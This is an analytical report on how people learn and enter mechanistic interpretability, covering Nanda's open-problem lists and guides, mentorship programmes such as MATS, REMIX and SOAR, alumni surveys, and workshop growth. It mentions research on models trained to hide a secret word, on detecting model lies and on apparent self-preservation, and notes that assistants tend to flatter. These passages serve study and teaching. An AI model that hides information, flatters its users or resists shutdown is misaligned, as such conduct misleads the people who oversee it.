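One A-rated problem is to train a transformer to sort lists of a fixed length and explain how it sorts them. The model reads four numbers, such as 4 6 2 9, followed by a marker, and has to output 2 4 6 9.

A short program can generate all the data. With numbers from 0 to 49 and no repeats, there are about 5.5 million possible lists, each with a known answer. The model does only one task, so it can be tiny and quick to train. Nanda suggests adapting existing training code and checking that the next smaller model can't do the task before analysing anything.

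He also recommends thinking about how to design the weights by hand. After the model writes 2, the next number should be the smallest in the list that is greater than 2. A plausible guess, then, is that an attention head attends from the number just written to the next larger one and copies it.

The learner can test this guess with the QK and OV tables from the framework paper. Without the marker, each table has only 2,500 entries, so it fits in one picture. If the guess is right, the QK table should favour the next number up and the OV table should show copying. The learner can also test the guess on a list with a repeated number. Given 4 4 2 9, a head following this rule would skip the second 4, so the model should write 2 4 9.

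Another question on the list, how models learn a task from a few examples in the prompt, is harder. Nobody can write down the right explanation in advance, the behaviour may involve many parts of a large model, and a beginner wouldn't know which experiment to run first. Nanda rated the question between C and D.

### Weekend hackathons

Nanda wrote a shortened version of his guide for a weekend hackathon on mechanistic interpretability run by Apart Research, an AI safety organisation. He told participants to choose a problem quickly, copy from existing notebooks and look things up when they got stuck. He thought they could make progress on any problem rated A and perhaps on some rated B.

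His expectations varied by area. People who wanted to do little coding could look for patterns in the texts that activate a neuron, then test their guesses on new texts. He thought algorithmic tasks offered the best chance of a complete explanation, and he expected people who chose toy language models to make some progress but not reach a finished result. He also said that a weekend spent only learning would count as a success.

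That is reasonable for an introduction, but it makes the events hard to assess as research. One person used a hackathon to study how GPT-2 continues sequences such as "Monday, Tuesday". They reported in the later tracker that one attention head helped produce the next item in several kinds of sequence. They also called the work "rushed and crude" and said they hoped to continue it.

### What came of the problems?

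Bailey's *200 Concrete Problems In Interpretability Spreadsheet* has the best record of results. Of its first 90 problems, 17 link to some work. Links are much more common among problems with a difficulty rating of simply A (8 of 11) than among the rest (9 of 79).

All eight linked A-rated projects are code, notebooks or informal documents. One appears to be a student's final project for a university course. The entry on finding the larger of two numbers also mentions work towards a computer-checked proof about a similar model. Research papers appear beside only five problems, all rated B or C.

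These links don't show that the list prompted the work. A note beside one paper says only that it "may tackle" the problem, and its researchers might never have seen the list. Personal notes are better evidence. For example, the person who built the later tracker signed up for five superposition problems in April and May 2023, and one of those entries links to a finished post. Other people left a name, a date and an email address, but no result.

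The record is also incomplete because people had to report their own work and wait for approval. Some probably finished a problem without reporting it, and many more may have tried one and given up. The later tracker shows a name or a result beside only 12 of its 339 entries, and it lacks many of the results in Bailey's spreadsheet. The evidence suggests that some people used the list to find a first project, and that the easiest problems were the most likely to lead to something they could share. It can't show how many of them became researchers or would have started without the list.

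### An agenda for the field

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) has the same title as the later tracker but a different purpose. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues call their paper a "forward-facing review" of problems the field may benefit from prioritising, including how to improve its methods and apply them to particular scientific and engineering goals.

Those are important questions, but a beginner can't learn from them which model to load or what to measure first. The paper is more useful for understanding why a small project might matter. For example, someone who finds that an ablation gives a misleading result can connect it to the larger problem of unreliable methods.

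*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* has many authors, and its LessWrong version warns that its perspectives "do not necessarily reflect the views of any individual author". Nanda, a co-author, recommends the paper as a quick way to survey the field but tells newcomers not to defer to it too much, because strongly opinionated researchers wrote their own sections.

### How the advice changed by 2025

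Nanda published a new guide in September 2025. It still emphasizes writing code early, starting small and doubting exciting results, but it sets stricter time limits and offers far fewer projects.

| | 2022–23 advice | September 2025 guide |
|---|---|---|
| Learning the basics | Meet a criterion for each step | Move on after a month at most |
| First research | Extend a paper or choose a problem rated A or B | Throwaway projects of one to five days |
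| Suggested projects | More than 300 | Seven |
| Models | Toy models and GPT-2 | Often newer open models, such as Qwen3 |
| AI assistants | Barely mentioned | Used for tutoring, reading and coding |

After two to four weeks of these short projects, learners move on to research sprints of one or two weeks. They review each sprint and change topic unless the work is going very well. Nanda says that learning to produce good research ideas takes a long time, so beginners should borrow one from a paper or a mentor.

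Most of the guide's seven projects extend recent work. One is to replicate a study that found a single direction controlling whether a model refuses requests, then repeat the experiment on another model. Another is to find the secret word that a researcher has trained a model to hide. The guide lists the skills newcomers would practise in each project, which makes it easier to choose a project without knowing which results matter most.

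For difficult papers, Nanda also suggests giving an AI assistant the framework paper and asking for exercises on it. He recommends that learners ask the assistant to criticise their explanations but pretend that someone else wrote them, since assistants tend to flatter. For coding tutorials, he tells learners not to paste in generated code. He reports no test of whether this advice helps people learn more.

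### Do the lists go out of date?

Lists of open problems go out of date quickly. In July 2024, Nanda added a note to the problem list saying that he no longer recommended it as a reliable source of worthwhile problems, noting, for example, that it did not cover sparse autoencoders. Fourteen months later, in his new guide, he described incremental research on sparse autoencoders as a fad that was nearly over. He also advised against new work on toy algorithmic tasks and said that finding another circuit was no longer enough for a novel contribution.

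Some people kept using the old list after Nanda's warning. At least four signed up for problems among the first 90 in Bailey's spreadsheet, the last in May 2025, and two of them chose algorithmic tasks. They may not have seen the warning, because it is on the first post in the series and the spreadsheet's introduction doesn't repeat it.

Someone can still learn to train and analyse a small model by explaining how it sorts lists, even if the answer no longer interests researchers, but someone hoping to publish could waste months on such a problem. Nanda said his 2024 reading list also badly needed an update a year and a half after he wrote it, but that even about a year of use had made it worth the effort.

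### One person's preferences

Nanda wrote the reading lists, the guides, the glossary and the problem list, and created the software that many of the problems use. He acknowledges that the guides link heavily to his own work. In the first guide, he explained that few other people were making resources for newcomers. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* gives some support for that explanation, since Nanda or Chris Olah is the first author of six of the seven works it names as the field's most accessible introductions.

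A reading list can pass on the gaps in its author's own reading to beginners. Nanda's 2022 list put most academic interpretability work in its lowest priority group, and he told a commenter that he had rarely found such work useful but hadn't read it widely. A newcomer who followed the list could therefore miss the earlier NLP research on what probes can and can't show. Nanda labelled these judgements as personal and said that others in the field would disagree, but a beginner has little basis for deciding when to disagree with him.

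The spreadsheet suggests that his enthusiasm wasn't the main influence on which problems people finished. He said algorithmic tasks excited him less than some other areas, yet they account for 11 of the 17 problems with linked work. None of the 23 problems on toy language models has linked work, although he thought researchers could learn a lot about larger models from that area. He had rated most of the completed algorithmic tasks as easy.

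## What does a mentor add, and what do mentorship programmes report?

A beginner who picks a problem from a public list still has to judge alone whether a result means anything and whether to continue. Guides offer general advice on both, but a mentor can look at the beginner's own plots and point out what is wrong. Several programmes pair newcomers with mentors for this reason. MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security), a fellowship for AI safety researchers, is one of the best documented.

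### What supervision supplies

In his 2025 call for applicants, *Neel Nanda MATS Applications Open Due Aug 29*, Nanda distinguishes day-to-day coding from "research taste", the judgement needed to choose a good problem, design a clean experiment or abandon a dead end. Taste takes a long time to acquire because feedback on such decisions is slow and unclear, but someone who has it can apply it quickly. He sees his main role as lending his taste to beginners while they develop their own.

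Suppose a beginner trains a probe to tell true statements from false ones with 95% accuracy. If most of the false statements contain the word "not", the probe may be detecting negation. An experienced supervisor would probably ask about the wording straight away, and the beginner could rebuild the dataset in an afternoon. Without that help, the beginner might spend a month experimenting with a "truth direction" that mostly tracks negation.

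Choosing a question of the right size is harder to reduce to a rule. The Inside View's interview *Neel Nanda on mechanistic interpretability* covers the origins of a project on universality, the idea that different networks learn similar internal solutions. The project began in an early MATS round, when Nanda was mentoring nine people at once. It moved from modular addition (addition that wraps round, as on a clock), which he had already studied, to permutation groups, which describe ways of reordering objects.

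That step suits a beginner. Five objects have 120 possible reorderings, so a program can list all 14,400 ordered pairs and the correct result of combining each one. But unlike in addition, the order of combination matters, so the beginner can't simply reuse the old explanation. A mentor who has studied the easier case can see that the next one is feasible but not trivial.

Published research rarely records which ideas a mentor talked someone out of, or when the mentor advised stopping. Most evidence about this part of mentoring comes from mentors' and students' own accounts.

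Mentors also introduce people to each other, although participants make many of these connections themselves. In a 2024 alumni survey by MATS, 63% of respondents had met a research collaborator through the programme. 82% rated their peers as a significant source of value, compared with 72% who rated their mentors that way. The less helpful mentors generally had very little time for their scholars or less mentoring experience.

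### How MATS works

MATS places about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors in each cohort. It has seven tracks, including policy, computer security and biosecurity, so interpretability is only one of its subjects.

MATS began selection for its winter 2027 cohort with a general application and a 20-minute reasoning test. Applicants who advance on the empirical track, which covers experimental research, take one or two further tests of research taste and coding. They then apply to streams, each led by one or more mentors with a shared agenda. Mentors may interview applicants or set them a task before ranking them, and final offers depend on the preferences of both mentors and applicants.

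The MATS fellowship lasts 12 weeks, usually in Berkeley or London. It pays a stipend of $6,400 a month and covers housing, meals and computing costs. Since the winter of 2023–24, fellows have had research managers, who introduced weekly check-ins with fellows and structured reports to mentors, according to MATS's *Winter 2024*. Fellows can apply for an extension afterwards to continue their research. MATS's *Summer 2026* puts the acceptance rate for recent extensions at roughly 80%.

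Nanda's interpretability stream has a separate and much longer selection process. Applicants spend about 12 hours, and at most 20, on an interpretability problem of their choice, then submit a write-up of what they learned. They are allowed to use AI assistants because Nanda wants to see how well they work with their usual tools.

About 32 people then join a paid, five-week online phase. They spend the first three weeks part-time on reading, talks and small projects, and the last two full-time on a research sprint in pairs. About eight continue to the 12-week programme, chosen mainly for their work in the sprint. Each pair meets Nanda for 90 minutes a week, 18 hours in total, gets some support by message, and tries to write a paper. *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (2025) describes a five-week phase of the same size for the following round.

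The online phase trains participants and selects among them over a long period. About three quarters go no further, and Nanda warns that some find the competition very stressful. Of those who went no further in the summer 2025 round, five found other MATS mentors as a result of taking part, and Nanda helped eight to ten turn their sprint projects into papers. One project from an earlier sprint grew into *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B* (Caples, Nainani and colleagues, 2025), a paper on finding circuits of sparse autoencoder features in a nine-billion-parameter model.

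Other streams work differently. According to MATS's *Autumn 2026*, Anthropic's mentors share a stream in which they pitch projects, fellows may propose their own, and the organisers match people to projects based on their interests.

### REMIX and the Summer of Open AI Research

Redwood Research took a more centralised approach with REMIX, a month-long programme in the winter of 2022–23 that dealt only with mechanistic interpretability. It planned for 30 to 50 participants, who would spend the first week on exercises, such as replicating results on induction heads and on the "Mary" and "John" task, and then do research in small groups. Redwood told a prospective applicant that staff would direct the research by default, so participants did not need to arrive with a plan.

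With so many people working in parallel, the organisers needed a quick way to judge their explanations. They used causal scrubbing, a method Redwood had recently developed. A researcher states which parts of a model matter for a behaviour and what information each part carries. The method then swaps in activations from other inputs wherever the explanation implies this should make no difference. If the behaviour changes, the explanation is wrong or incomplete, but an explanation that passes could still be wrong.

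Redwood planned to require this test for all serious results. The test could do some of a mentor's work in catching bad explanations, but it couldn't show whether a question was worth asking. Buck Shlegeris, who helped design Redwood's earlier bootcamp, worried about the choice of questions. He called the work "streetlight interpretability" because Redwood had chosen behaviours it expected to be easy to explain. Redwood Research's page on REMIX describes its aims and methods but gives no figures for what participants produced or did next.

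EleutherAI, an open research community that organises much of its work on Discord, ran its first Summer of Open AI Research (SOAR) in August 2025 with no budget. Researchers from EleutherAI and other organisations proposed 12 projects, and the organisers accepted 142 participants. EleutherAI reports in its retrospective that two projects stopped after the first week and that 99 participants, or 70%, were still active at the end. That is a good rate for a free programme that people could easily leave.

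Workshops accepted at least four of the resulting papers, and for most of the participants involved it was their first publication. The four papers have 27 authors, so most of the 99 participants were not among them, although other projects produced software or a website and some papers were still under submission. SOAR also covered much more than interpretability. Two of the four papers are about piano music and audio compression, and only one, on using directions in activation space to reduce false statements, is close to interpretability.

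| | Nanda's MATS stream | REMIX | SOAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | About 32, then about 8 | 30–50 planned | 142 |
| Who chooses the question | Fellows, with his advice | Redwood staff by default | Project leaders, in advance |
| Payment | Stipend | Pay and housing | None |
| Reported output | Conference papers by all recent fellows | No figures | At least four workshop papers |

### What MATS alumni report

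The 2024 survey covered the first four MATS programmes. Of the 72 respondents, 49% were working or interning in AI alignment or control, and another 29% were doing alignment research independently. Since starting MATS, 68% had published alignment research, most commonly as a LessWrong post.

Only 46% of alumni answered the survey. That response rate implies about 157 alumni, of whom 56 reported doing alignment work. The true share was between 36%, if none of the alumni who didn't answer did alignment work, and 90%, if all of them did. It was probably well inside that range, but people who had left the field had less reason to reply.

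MATS now reports on its website that 75% of its pre-2026 alumni work in "AI alignment, transparency, and security". That figure covers every track, so it doesn't show how many became interpretability researchers. Nanda's own mentoring record is more specific to interpretability. As of 2025, he had mentored 50 junior researchers over three years, and seven alumni of the programme were doing interpretability research at leading AI companies.

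The survey is more informative about what alumni valued and regretted. One said that most of their understanding of the transformer architecture came from contact with experienced researchers. Another thought they would have become a better engineer by staying in their old job, and a third left the programme feeling that they didn't belong in the AI safety community.

A later survey, in the third quarter of 2025, had 123 respondents. MATS treats the results as an upper bound because people chose whether to take part and engaged, successful alumni are heavily overrepresented. When asked how MATS had helped them, 32 named research or technical skill, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. Skill was the most common single answer, so MATS's conclusion that skills mattered less often than connections and credentials holds only if several answers are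 added together.

Publication records don't depend on who answers a survey, but they are also easy to misread. In MATS's *C3 — Do application features predict post-program publications?*, 31 of the 33 people who joined the extension after the summer 2024 programme had at least one publication, compared with 26 of the 42 who didn't join. The extension gave people more time with support, but it also attracted those who wanted to continue and admitted those with promising projects. Either the extra supported time or this selection could explain much of the gap.

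### Selection, training or a good reference?

A fellow might get a research job because of what they learned at MATS, because MATS had picked someone who would have succeeded anyway, or because employers trust the programme's name and the mentor's reference. *MATS 9 Retrospective and Advice* recommends that fellows not apply for jobs during the programme, saying that earning a good reference is a far better use of their time.

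*Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (2026), an audit of 17 programmes by an evaluation specialist, found that none had published a comparison group. It highlights that 30% of MATS survey respondents would have taken part without a stipend. As with ARENA's applicants, people that motivated may well have entered the field another way. In the same survey, 78% said their publication "possibly" or "probably" wouldn't have happened without MATS. That figure combines people who were fairly sure with people who only thought it possible.

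It is hard to tell how much Nanda's training phase helped his trainees. When 23 of them went through the summer 2026 application process, mentors put 13 (57%) on their ranked lists, compared with 19% of all finalists on the empirical track. MATS's *A4 — Did the special-advance pathways add value?* reports that 14 of the 23 had failed the central screening, and that mentors ranked eight of those 14. The training phase may have taught them a lot, or Nanda's long application task may have found good people whom the central screening missed. Some of the rankings may also have been Nanda's own, since he runs his own process.

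The audit proposes comparing people just above an admission cut-off with people just below it. If the two groups were almost equally promising when they applied, a later difference between them is probably due to the programme. This comparison depends on scores being imprecise near the cut-off, and some evidence suggests they are. An analysis by MATS (2026) found that application data explained only 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' ratings of fellows in three cohorts. Results on a standard coding test helped predict who got in but not how mentors later rated them.

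Mentors rated only people who had passed selection, so these figures don't show that selection is useless. Height would be a poor guide to performance among professional basketball players for the same reason, even though it strongly affects who becomes one.

The MATS waiting list could serve as a comparison group. In summer 2026, MATS made about 120 offers and put about 63 more people on the waiting list after mentors had ranked them. Researchers could check 18 months later how many people in each group worked in AI safety or had published. If the shares were 60% of 50 fellows and 45% of 50 people who narrowly missed a place, the standard error of the 15-point difference would be about 10 points, so chance could easily explain it. Combining several cohorts or programmes would reduce that error. Some people who missed out would also join another programme or get into MATS later, which would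 make the effect of MATS look smaller.

Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS, responded to the audit by saying that the programme mainly aims to get people into AI safety careers faster. He also objected to a suggestion that MATS admit people at random, because mentors volunteer their time and want to choose whom they work with. The cut-off comparison avoids this problem because it uses decisions MATS has already made.

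The audit has a more serious limitation: it measures the effect only on borderline applicants. Staff at MATS have said it is plausible that the top one to five scholars in a cohort account for most of its impact, and those people are rarely near the cut-off. The audit's author answered that outstanding applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help, so the programme may make less difference to them. Neither side has data to settle this.

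Even a good comparison of careers couldn't separate the effect of training from that of reputation, because fellows get both. Blind grading of work from fellows and from applicants who narrowly missed selection, like the practical test suggested for ARENA, could isolate the effect of training. Mentors' current ratings are little help in identifying which skills improved. MATS found that scores on four qualities mostly rose and fell together, which suggests that mentors were recording one overall impression.

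### How much influence should a few mentors have?

Mentors pass on their interests as well as their skills. Nanda tells applicants that he will be more excited about projects that match his interests, and that he is now fairly pessimistic about complete reverse engineering. People with a different view may not apply to him. He had supervised more than 30 MATS papers by 2025, so if he is wrong about which questions matter, many newcomers will have spent their first year on the wrong ones.

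MATS also selects its mentors. For winter 2024–25, 87 people applied to mentor and asked for 223 scholars in total, but MATS expected to accept only 80 scholars. It wanted its choice of mentors to reflect expert opinion from a range of perspectives within AI safety. That should prevent one person's taste from dominating, but it protects less against assumptions that most people in the field share.

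The case for shared mentors is that they also spread good habits. Nanda looks for scepticism in applicants, tells them to try the obvious method before a complicated one, and helps fellows think of other explanations for their results. Papers often differ in basic choices such as how to corrupt a prompt, so readers benefit when more researchers learn to question those choices. Shared standards are less worrying than shared topics because people can apply the same standards to very different questions.

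In practice, a fellow learns both in the same weekly meetings, and the influence can last well beyond them. Arthur Conmy, one of Nanda's former scholars, now works for him at Google DeepMind and leads a team on applied interpretability.

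## Has entry become easier, and for whom?

Programmes admit only a small share of applicants, so we can learn little about entry in general from their results. "Easier" could also mean that newcomers reproduce known results sooner, that more people enter, that they come from a wider range of backgrounds, or that more of them produce work that experts accept. One of these can improve without the others. For example, faster tools could bring in many people whose work experts don't accept.

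### Time to reproduce a known result

Better tools should have had their clearest effect here, but nobody seems to have measured it. In 2021, an outsider who wanted to find induction heads had to work out the test from the framework paper and write most of the code. Now it takes about a dozen lines of TransformerLens code, and free exercises include a worked solution. After building GPT-2 from scratch in a day, one ARENA 8.0 participant felt they had "learned months of work in just a few hours".

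That is an impression, and ARENA's self-study estimates are guesses. A fair test would time similar beginners on the same task, some using only the 2021 materials and others using today's. The second group is very unlikely to be slower, but the size of the difference is unknown. The time saved is probably largest for results that already have tutorials.

### How many people are entering?

The best figures come from the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, which has run three times. It received 143 submissions at ICML 2024, 320 at NeurIPS 2025 and 801 at ICML 2026, according to *An analysis of AI-generated content at the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop* by Arditi, Arcuschin and Lee (2026), who chaired the workshop's programme that year.

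The number of submissions can grow faster than the number of people writing them. The share of papers with a single author rose from about 9% in 2024 to 24% in 2026. The share from people who were first author on more than one submission rose from 6% to 19%, and one person was first author on six. Even so, these percentages imply roughly 700 different first authors in 2026, up from fewer than 140 in 2024.

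Machine learning as a whole also grew over the same period. Paper Copilot's *ICML 2024 Venue Overview* lists 9,653 submissions to the main ICML conference in 2024, and Heidelberg University's *ICML 2026* (2026) gives 23,918 for 2026.

| | 2024 | 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workshop submissions | 143 | 801 | 5.6 times |
| Workshop papers with one author | About 13 | About 200 | About 15 times |
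| Different first authors at the workshop (estimate) | Under 140 | About 700 | About 5 times |
| Submissions to the main ICML conference | 9,653 | 23,918 | 2.5 times |

If the workshop had grown only as fast as ICML, it would have received about 354 papers in 2026. A rule change may explain part of the excess. The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop (2024) excluded papers that a conference or journal had already accepted. In the workshop's 2026 call for papers, *Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026*, the organisers welcomed work that the main conference had accepted. That change could have added some papers by established researchers, though probably not hundreds.

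The number of AI safety papers at the main conferences has grown over a longer period. Researchers used a language model to classify the 55,794 papers that ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS accepted from 2019 to mid-2026, based on titles and abstracts. It labelled 2,328 of them as AI safety, including 657 on interpretability, the largest topic. Safety papers rose from 9 in 2019 to 101 in 2023 and 744 in 2025, then reached 999 in 2026 before NeurIPS had taken place. The boundary between safety research and neighbouring subjects is fuzzy, and the count excludes workshops, preprints and blogs, where many newcomers publish first.

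### Applicants and places

Interest in training has grown faster than the number of places. ARENA received about 330 applications for version 5.0, 280 for 6.0 and 370 for 7.0. It received 571 for 8.0, even though applications were open for 13 days, compared with 19 for 7.0.

| Programme | Applications | People taking part | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARENA 5.0 | About 330 | 28 | 8% |
| ARENA 6.0 | About 280 | 27 | 10% |
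| ARENA 7.0 | About 370 | 29 | 8% |
| ARENA 8.0 | 571 | 27 | 5% |
| Summer of Open AI Research, 2025 | Over 500 | 142 | Up to 28% |
| MATS, summer 2026 | About 2,200 | About 120 | 5% |

The shares are approximate, partly because four of the people in ARENA 7.0 had applied in earlier rounds. ARENA also gives two figures for 8.0. It says in one place that it made 30 offers and in another that it selected 35 people, eight of whom couldn't attend. Only the second figure is consistent with the 27 people who started. The 30 may be the number of places ARENA intended to fill.

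EleutherAI expected about 100 applications for its Summer of Open AI Research and got more than 500 in two weeks. It could accept a much larger share of them because the work was remote and the programme paid no stipends. The table's last row covers every subject MATS supports, so it doesn't show how many of the 2,200 applicants wanted to do interpretability. Summer 2026 was also the first round with a central review of applications, which makes it hard to compare with earlier rounds.

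Adding the rows together would count some people several times, since a rejected applicant often applies elsewhere. People also go from one programme to another. Some of ARENA 8.0's participants had recently finished another AI safety programme, and one alumnus of EleutherAI's programme thought it had helped them get into MATS. A course that a beginner might see as a first step may therefore admit people who have already taken one or two other steps.

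MATS grew from 31 fellows and 7 mentors in summer 2022 to 98 fellows and 57 mentors in summer 2025 (MATS, *Summer 2022*; *Summer 2025*), and planned for 120 fellows and 100 mentors in summer 2026. It has also moved to three cohorts a year. The number of fellows per mentor fell from more than four to just over one, so people who get a place probably receive more attention than they would have in 2022. Mentors are still scarce for everyone else, with 2,200 applicants for 120 places, or about 18 for each one.

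### Who gets in?

Most data on entrants' backgrounds comes from the programmes, which choose whom to admit. ARENA 8.0's participants came from the UK, the EU, the United States, Canada, India and Argentina, and some had trained in epidemiology, neuroscience or particle physics. They were ARENA's most academically senior cohort. Nearly half held or were pursuing a doctorate, compared with seven of 29 in the previous cohort.

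Women made up 6 of 27 participants in ARENA 6.0, 10 of 29 in 7.0 and 7 of 26 in 8.0. In groups this small, a difference of three or four people can look like a trend. ARENA advertises in fairly narrow channels to reach people who already know something about AI safety, so its intake doesn't represent everyone who might be interested.

MATS says it welcomes technical researchers with no machine learning experience if they show strong reasoning and research potential. This helps people such as physicists and mathematicians more than those without a technical background, who would still have to learn programming and linear algebra before starting. None of these programmes reports applicants' income or first language, which could matter as much as their degree subject.

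The evidence suggests that people with strong quantitative training from other fields can move into interpretability, and that some do. Little evidence shows whether the field has become easier to enter for people without that training.

### Work that experts accept

In 2024 the workshop accepted 93 of its 143 submissions (65%), which makes it a reasonable but undemanding target for a beginner. The 2026 workshop had room for about 200 posters at the venue, and papers that met its standard but didn't fit became virtual posters. A virtual poster gives its author a public result, but less chance to meet people who might offer advice or a job.

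Submissions to the 2024 workshop opened on 12 May and closed on 29 May. Authors needed an account on the reviewing site OpenReview, which could take up to two weeks to approve someone without an institutional email address. An independent researcher who heard about the workshop a week before the deadline might have been unable to submit even a finished paper.

People outside the main AI companies produce accepted work. Among about 2,300 safety papers from the main conferences, Google DeepMind had an author on 107, OpenAI on 74 and Anthropic on 51. Even if no paper is counted twice, about nine in ten had no identified author from any of the three. In 2026, only 150 of 954 papers had a confirmed link to a listed safety organisation or funder. *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers*, which has two authors, Min Xue and Artur Andrzejak, was a spotlight paper at ICML 2026, which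 Heidelberg University says puts it in the top 2.2% of submissions.

These figures do not show how many beginners have succeeded, because most authors outside the companies may be professors and doctoral students who already had supervisors, equipment and publishing experience. Conference papers also leave out much of the companies' work, since Anthropic publishes its main interpretability results on its own site. To measure entry, someone would need to identify first-time interpretability authors and check whether they had published in machine learning before.

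### Did the learning resources cause the growth?

In 2024, the organisers of the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop thought entry had become easier, at least in part. They called introductory materials, beginner-friendly tutorials and open software "a significant contributor" to the field's rapid growth, though they gave no data for the claim. They were well placed to judge, but one of them, Neel Nanda, had made several of the resources they cited.

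Timing is the main reason it is hard to tell what drew newcomers to the field. TransformerLens, Nanda's guides and ChatGPT all appeared in 2022 or around the end of that year. A student who started in 2023 may have come because of a good tutorial, or because a chatbot had made language models seem worth understanding. The student may have used the tutorial in either case, so we can't tell which explanation is right by counting its users.

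Funding also grew, and some of it paid for the resources themselves. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, appears in the acknowledgments of 120 of the safety papers at the main conferences, while the next most acknowledged philanthropic funder appears in ten. MATS could hardly have grown from 31 fellows to 120 without funding, however good the tutorials were.

The workshop grew more than twice as fast as ICML, so the general growth of machine learning can't be the whole explanation. The difference could come from safety funding, wider interest in how language models work, or features of the research itself. Workshops on other subjects are multiplying too, and ICML (2026) received 247 workshop proposals, up from about 150 a year earlier.

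Tutorials also explain the timing of the most recent jump poorly. Submissions rose from 320 to 801 in seven months, but the best-known software and exercises had already been available for about three years. Coding agents had improved much more recently. Arditi and colleagues think AI tools probably played a significant part, along with the natural growth of the field, but they don't try to separate the two. The rise in single-author papers fits their view, since an agent can do work that once required a collaborator.

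The resources probably helped many people who were already interested get started, but it is unclear whether they made the field much larger. With little effort, the workshop could ask each first author when they entered the field, what they used to learn it, and what they would have done without those resources. Answers to the last question would be guesses, but they would be better evidence than a growth curve.

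### Learning with an AI assistant

An AI assistant can explain an equation at any hour, write code for a patching experiment and find out why two matrices don't match. For someone without a teacher, this removes many of the small obstacles that used to stop a project. In his September 2025 guide, Nanda said his recent MATS scholars had been strikingly better than those of six months earlier, and he attributed a good part of the difference to better language models.

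That is an experienced supervisor's observation, but he was comparing different people. Competition for places may have brought in stronger scholars, and scholars who produce more with an assistant haven't necessarily learned more. Nanda also advises people to rewrite key experiments by hand before publishing if an assistant wrote most of the code, in case the assistant introduced bugs.

Tan (2025), in *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, calls interpretability "a dream problem for research agents" because the experiments run entirely on a computer and researchers can test the findings causally. Tan thinks that models such as Claude and Gemini already do this research when told to, and that in 2025 the hard part became reviewing and trusting experiments rather than running them.

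Tan's system for evaluating such work, MechEvalAgent, checks whether the research followed its plan, whether the experiments give the same result when rerun, and whether the findings generalise. The third check is the hardest for a beginner to do through effort alone. For example, a probe that detects the word "not" instead of falsehood would give the same accuracy on every rerun, so someone has to think of testing it on different wording to find the error.

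The 2026 workshop shows what can happen when authors skip that step. Arditi and two colleagues ran every submission and review through Pangram, software that estimates whether a passage reads as if a language model wrote it. Before review, they also checked for incomprehensible abstracts and invented references, and rejected 59 papers on those grounds. Although all three are specialists, they often read an abstract three times without understanding its claims.

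Papers in which Pangram flagged a lot of text as AI-written had a much lower acceptance rate. More than 90% of the spotlight papers had under a quarter of their text flagged. This doesn't prove that using AI makes research worse. Pangram measures writing style, so it can't identify a paper whose author wrote the text but let an agent do all the experiments. It may also flag a sound study by someone who used a model to improve their English. Some reviewers may have marked papers down because the prose annoyed them.

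Reviews are changing too, and that may be worse for newcomers. Nearly all of the 2024 reviews read as human-written. By 2026, half had at least one passage flagged as AI-generated, and 17% were flagged throughout. For heavily AI-generated papers, the average score was 3.82 in AI-generated reviews and 3.08 in human-written ones. Among the 24 such papers that received both kinds of review, scores in the AI-generated reviews were 1.38 points higher on average.

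A workshop review may be the only expert opinion a beginner without a mentor gets. If the reviewer has passed the paper to a language model, the beginner may get encouragement when they needed someone to find the flaw. More submissions also mean more work for the same volunteers, which gives them a reason to hand their reviewing to a language model.

Publishers have started to respond. A reader commented on the workshop analysis that single-author papers at *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* had increased 13-fold in a year. The journal has decided to limit authors who submit only solo papers to two a year, or four if they review for it. Someone who always has eight co-authors can submit nine. The limit shouldn't trouble a careful beginner, but it favours people with collaborators. Arditi and colleagues suggest publishing the authors' names on every submission after review, even if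 it is rejected, so that people take responsibility for what they send. That might also deter a nervous first-time author with an honest but weak paper.

### How far can someone get alone?

Nanda wrote in 2025 that mechanistic interpretability is "an unusually easy field to learn about on your own" because it has a lot of teaching material, needs little computing power and gives quick feedback. All three reasons are fair for the basics, where a learner can patch GPT-2 in a free online notebook and see the effect in minutes.

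Quick feedback helps people learn only some of the skills, however. Judging research ideas takes much longer to learn, and in the same guide Nanda tells people to make finding a mentor a major priority. This is consistent with what he said about learning the field, because doing original research in it is harder.

His guide also assumes basic Python and some machine learning, and prioritizes linear algebra over all other mathematics. He recommends a $20-a-month subscription to a good AI assistant where possible, but names a free alternative. Someone who starts without the mathematics or programming may need many months before the field seems easy.

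Computing power becomes a problem when learners move to larger models. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of GPT-2 small take up about 0.25 gigabytes. The 27-billion-parameter Qwen model that Nanda's team used to check Anthropic's global workspace paper needs 54 gigabytes, and the largest Llama 3 model needs 810. These figures don't include saved activations. Remote services such as NDIF help only with the models they host.

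MATS gives each fellow $24,000 for computing, a large advantage over independent researchers. If a suitable processor costs $3 an hour, that pays for 8,000 hours, enough to run almost four processors continuously for 12 weeks. An independent researcher can do good work on small models for a tiny fraction of that, but may struggle to show that a finding holds in a large model.

Closed weights are a barrier that money doesn't remove. Outsiders can send prompts to Claude but can't read its activations. When Anthropic publishes a finding about Claude, outsiders have to look for the same thing in an open model. If they don't find it, they can't easily tell whether Anthropic was wrong or the models differ.

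Location matters less for learning than for supervision. The free exercises work anywhere with an internet connection, while ARENA and MATS expect most people to come to London or Berkeley. MATS pays for travel and, where necessary, a US visa. This helps people who lack money, but not those who can't leave a job or family for three months. EleutherAI's remote programme suits them better. It had 142 places in 2025, more than MATS planned for summer 2026, but unlike MATS it provided no stipend or computing budget.

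### The turn to pragmatic interpretability

People who do learn alone also have to notice when the field changes direction. The clearest recent case is Nanda's team at Google DeepMind. Nanda had studied for years how to reverse engineer networks completely, but by September 2025 he had concluded that this was the wrong aim. In December he said he was taking a much more pragmatic approach. Researchers who work this way start from a useful task, such as detecting when a model lies, and look for whatever understanding of the model will help.

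In some ways this makes entry easier. Pragmatic researchers try simple methods first, including ones that don't look inside the model. Nanda supervised a project on apparent self-preservation in advanced models that needed only simple methods of this kind. A newcomer could contribute to work like that without learning tensor products.

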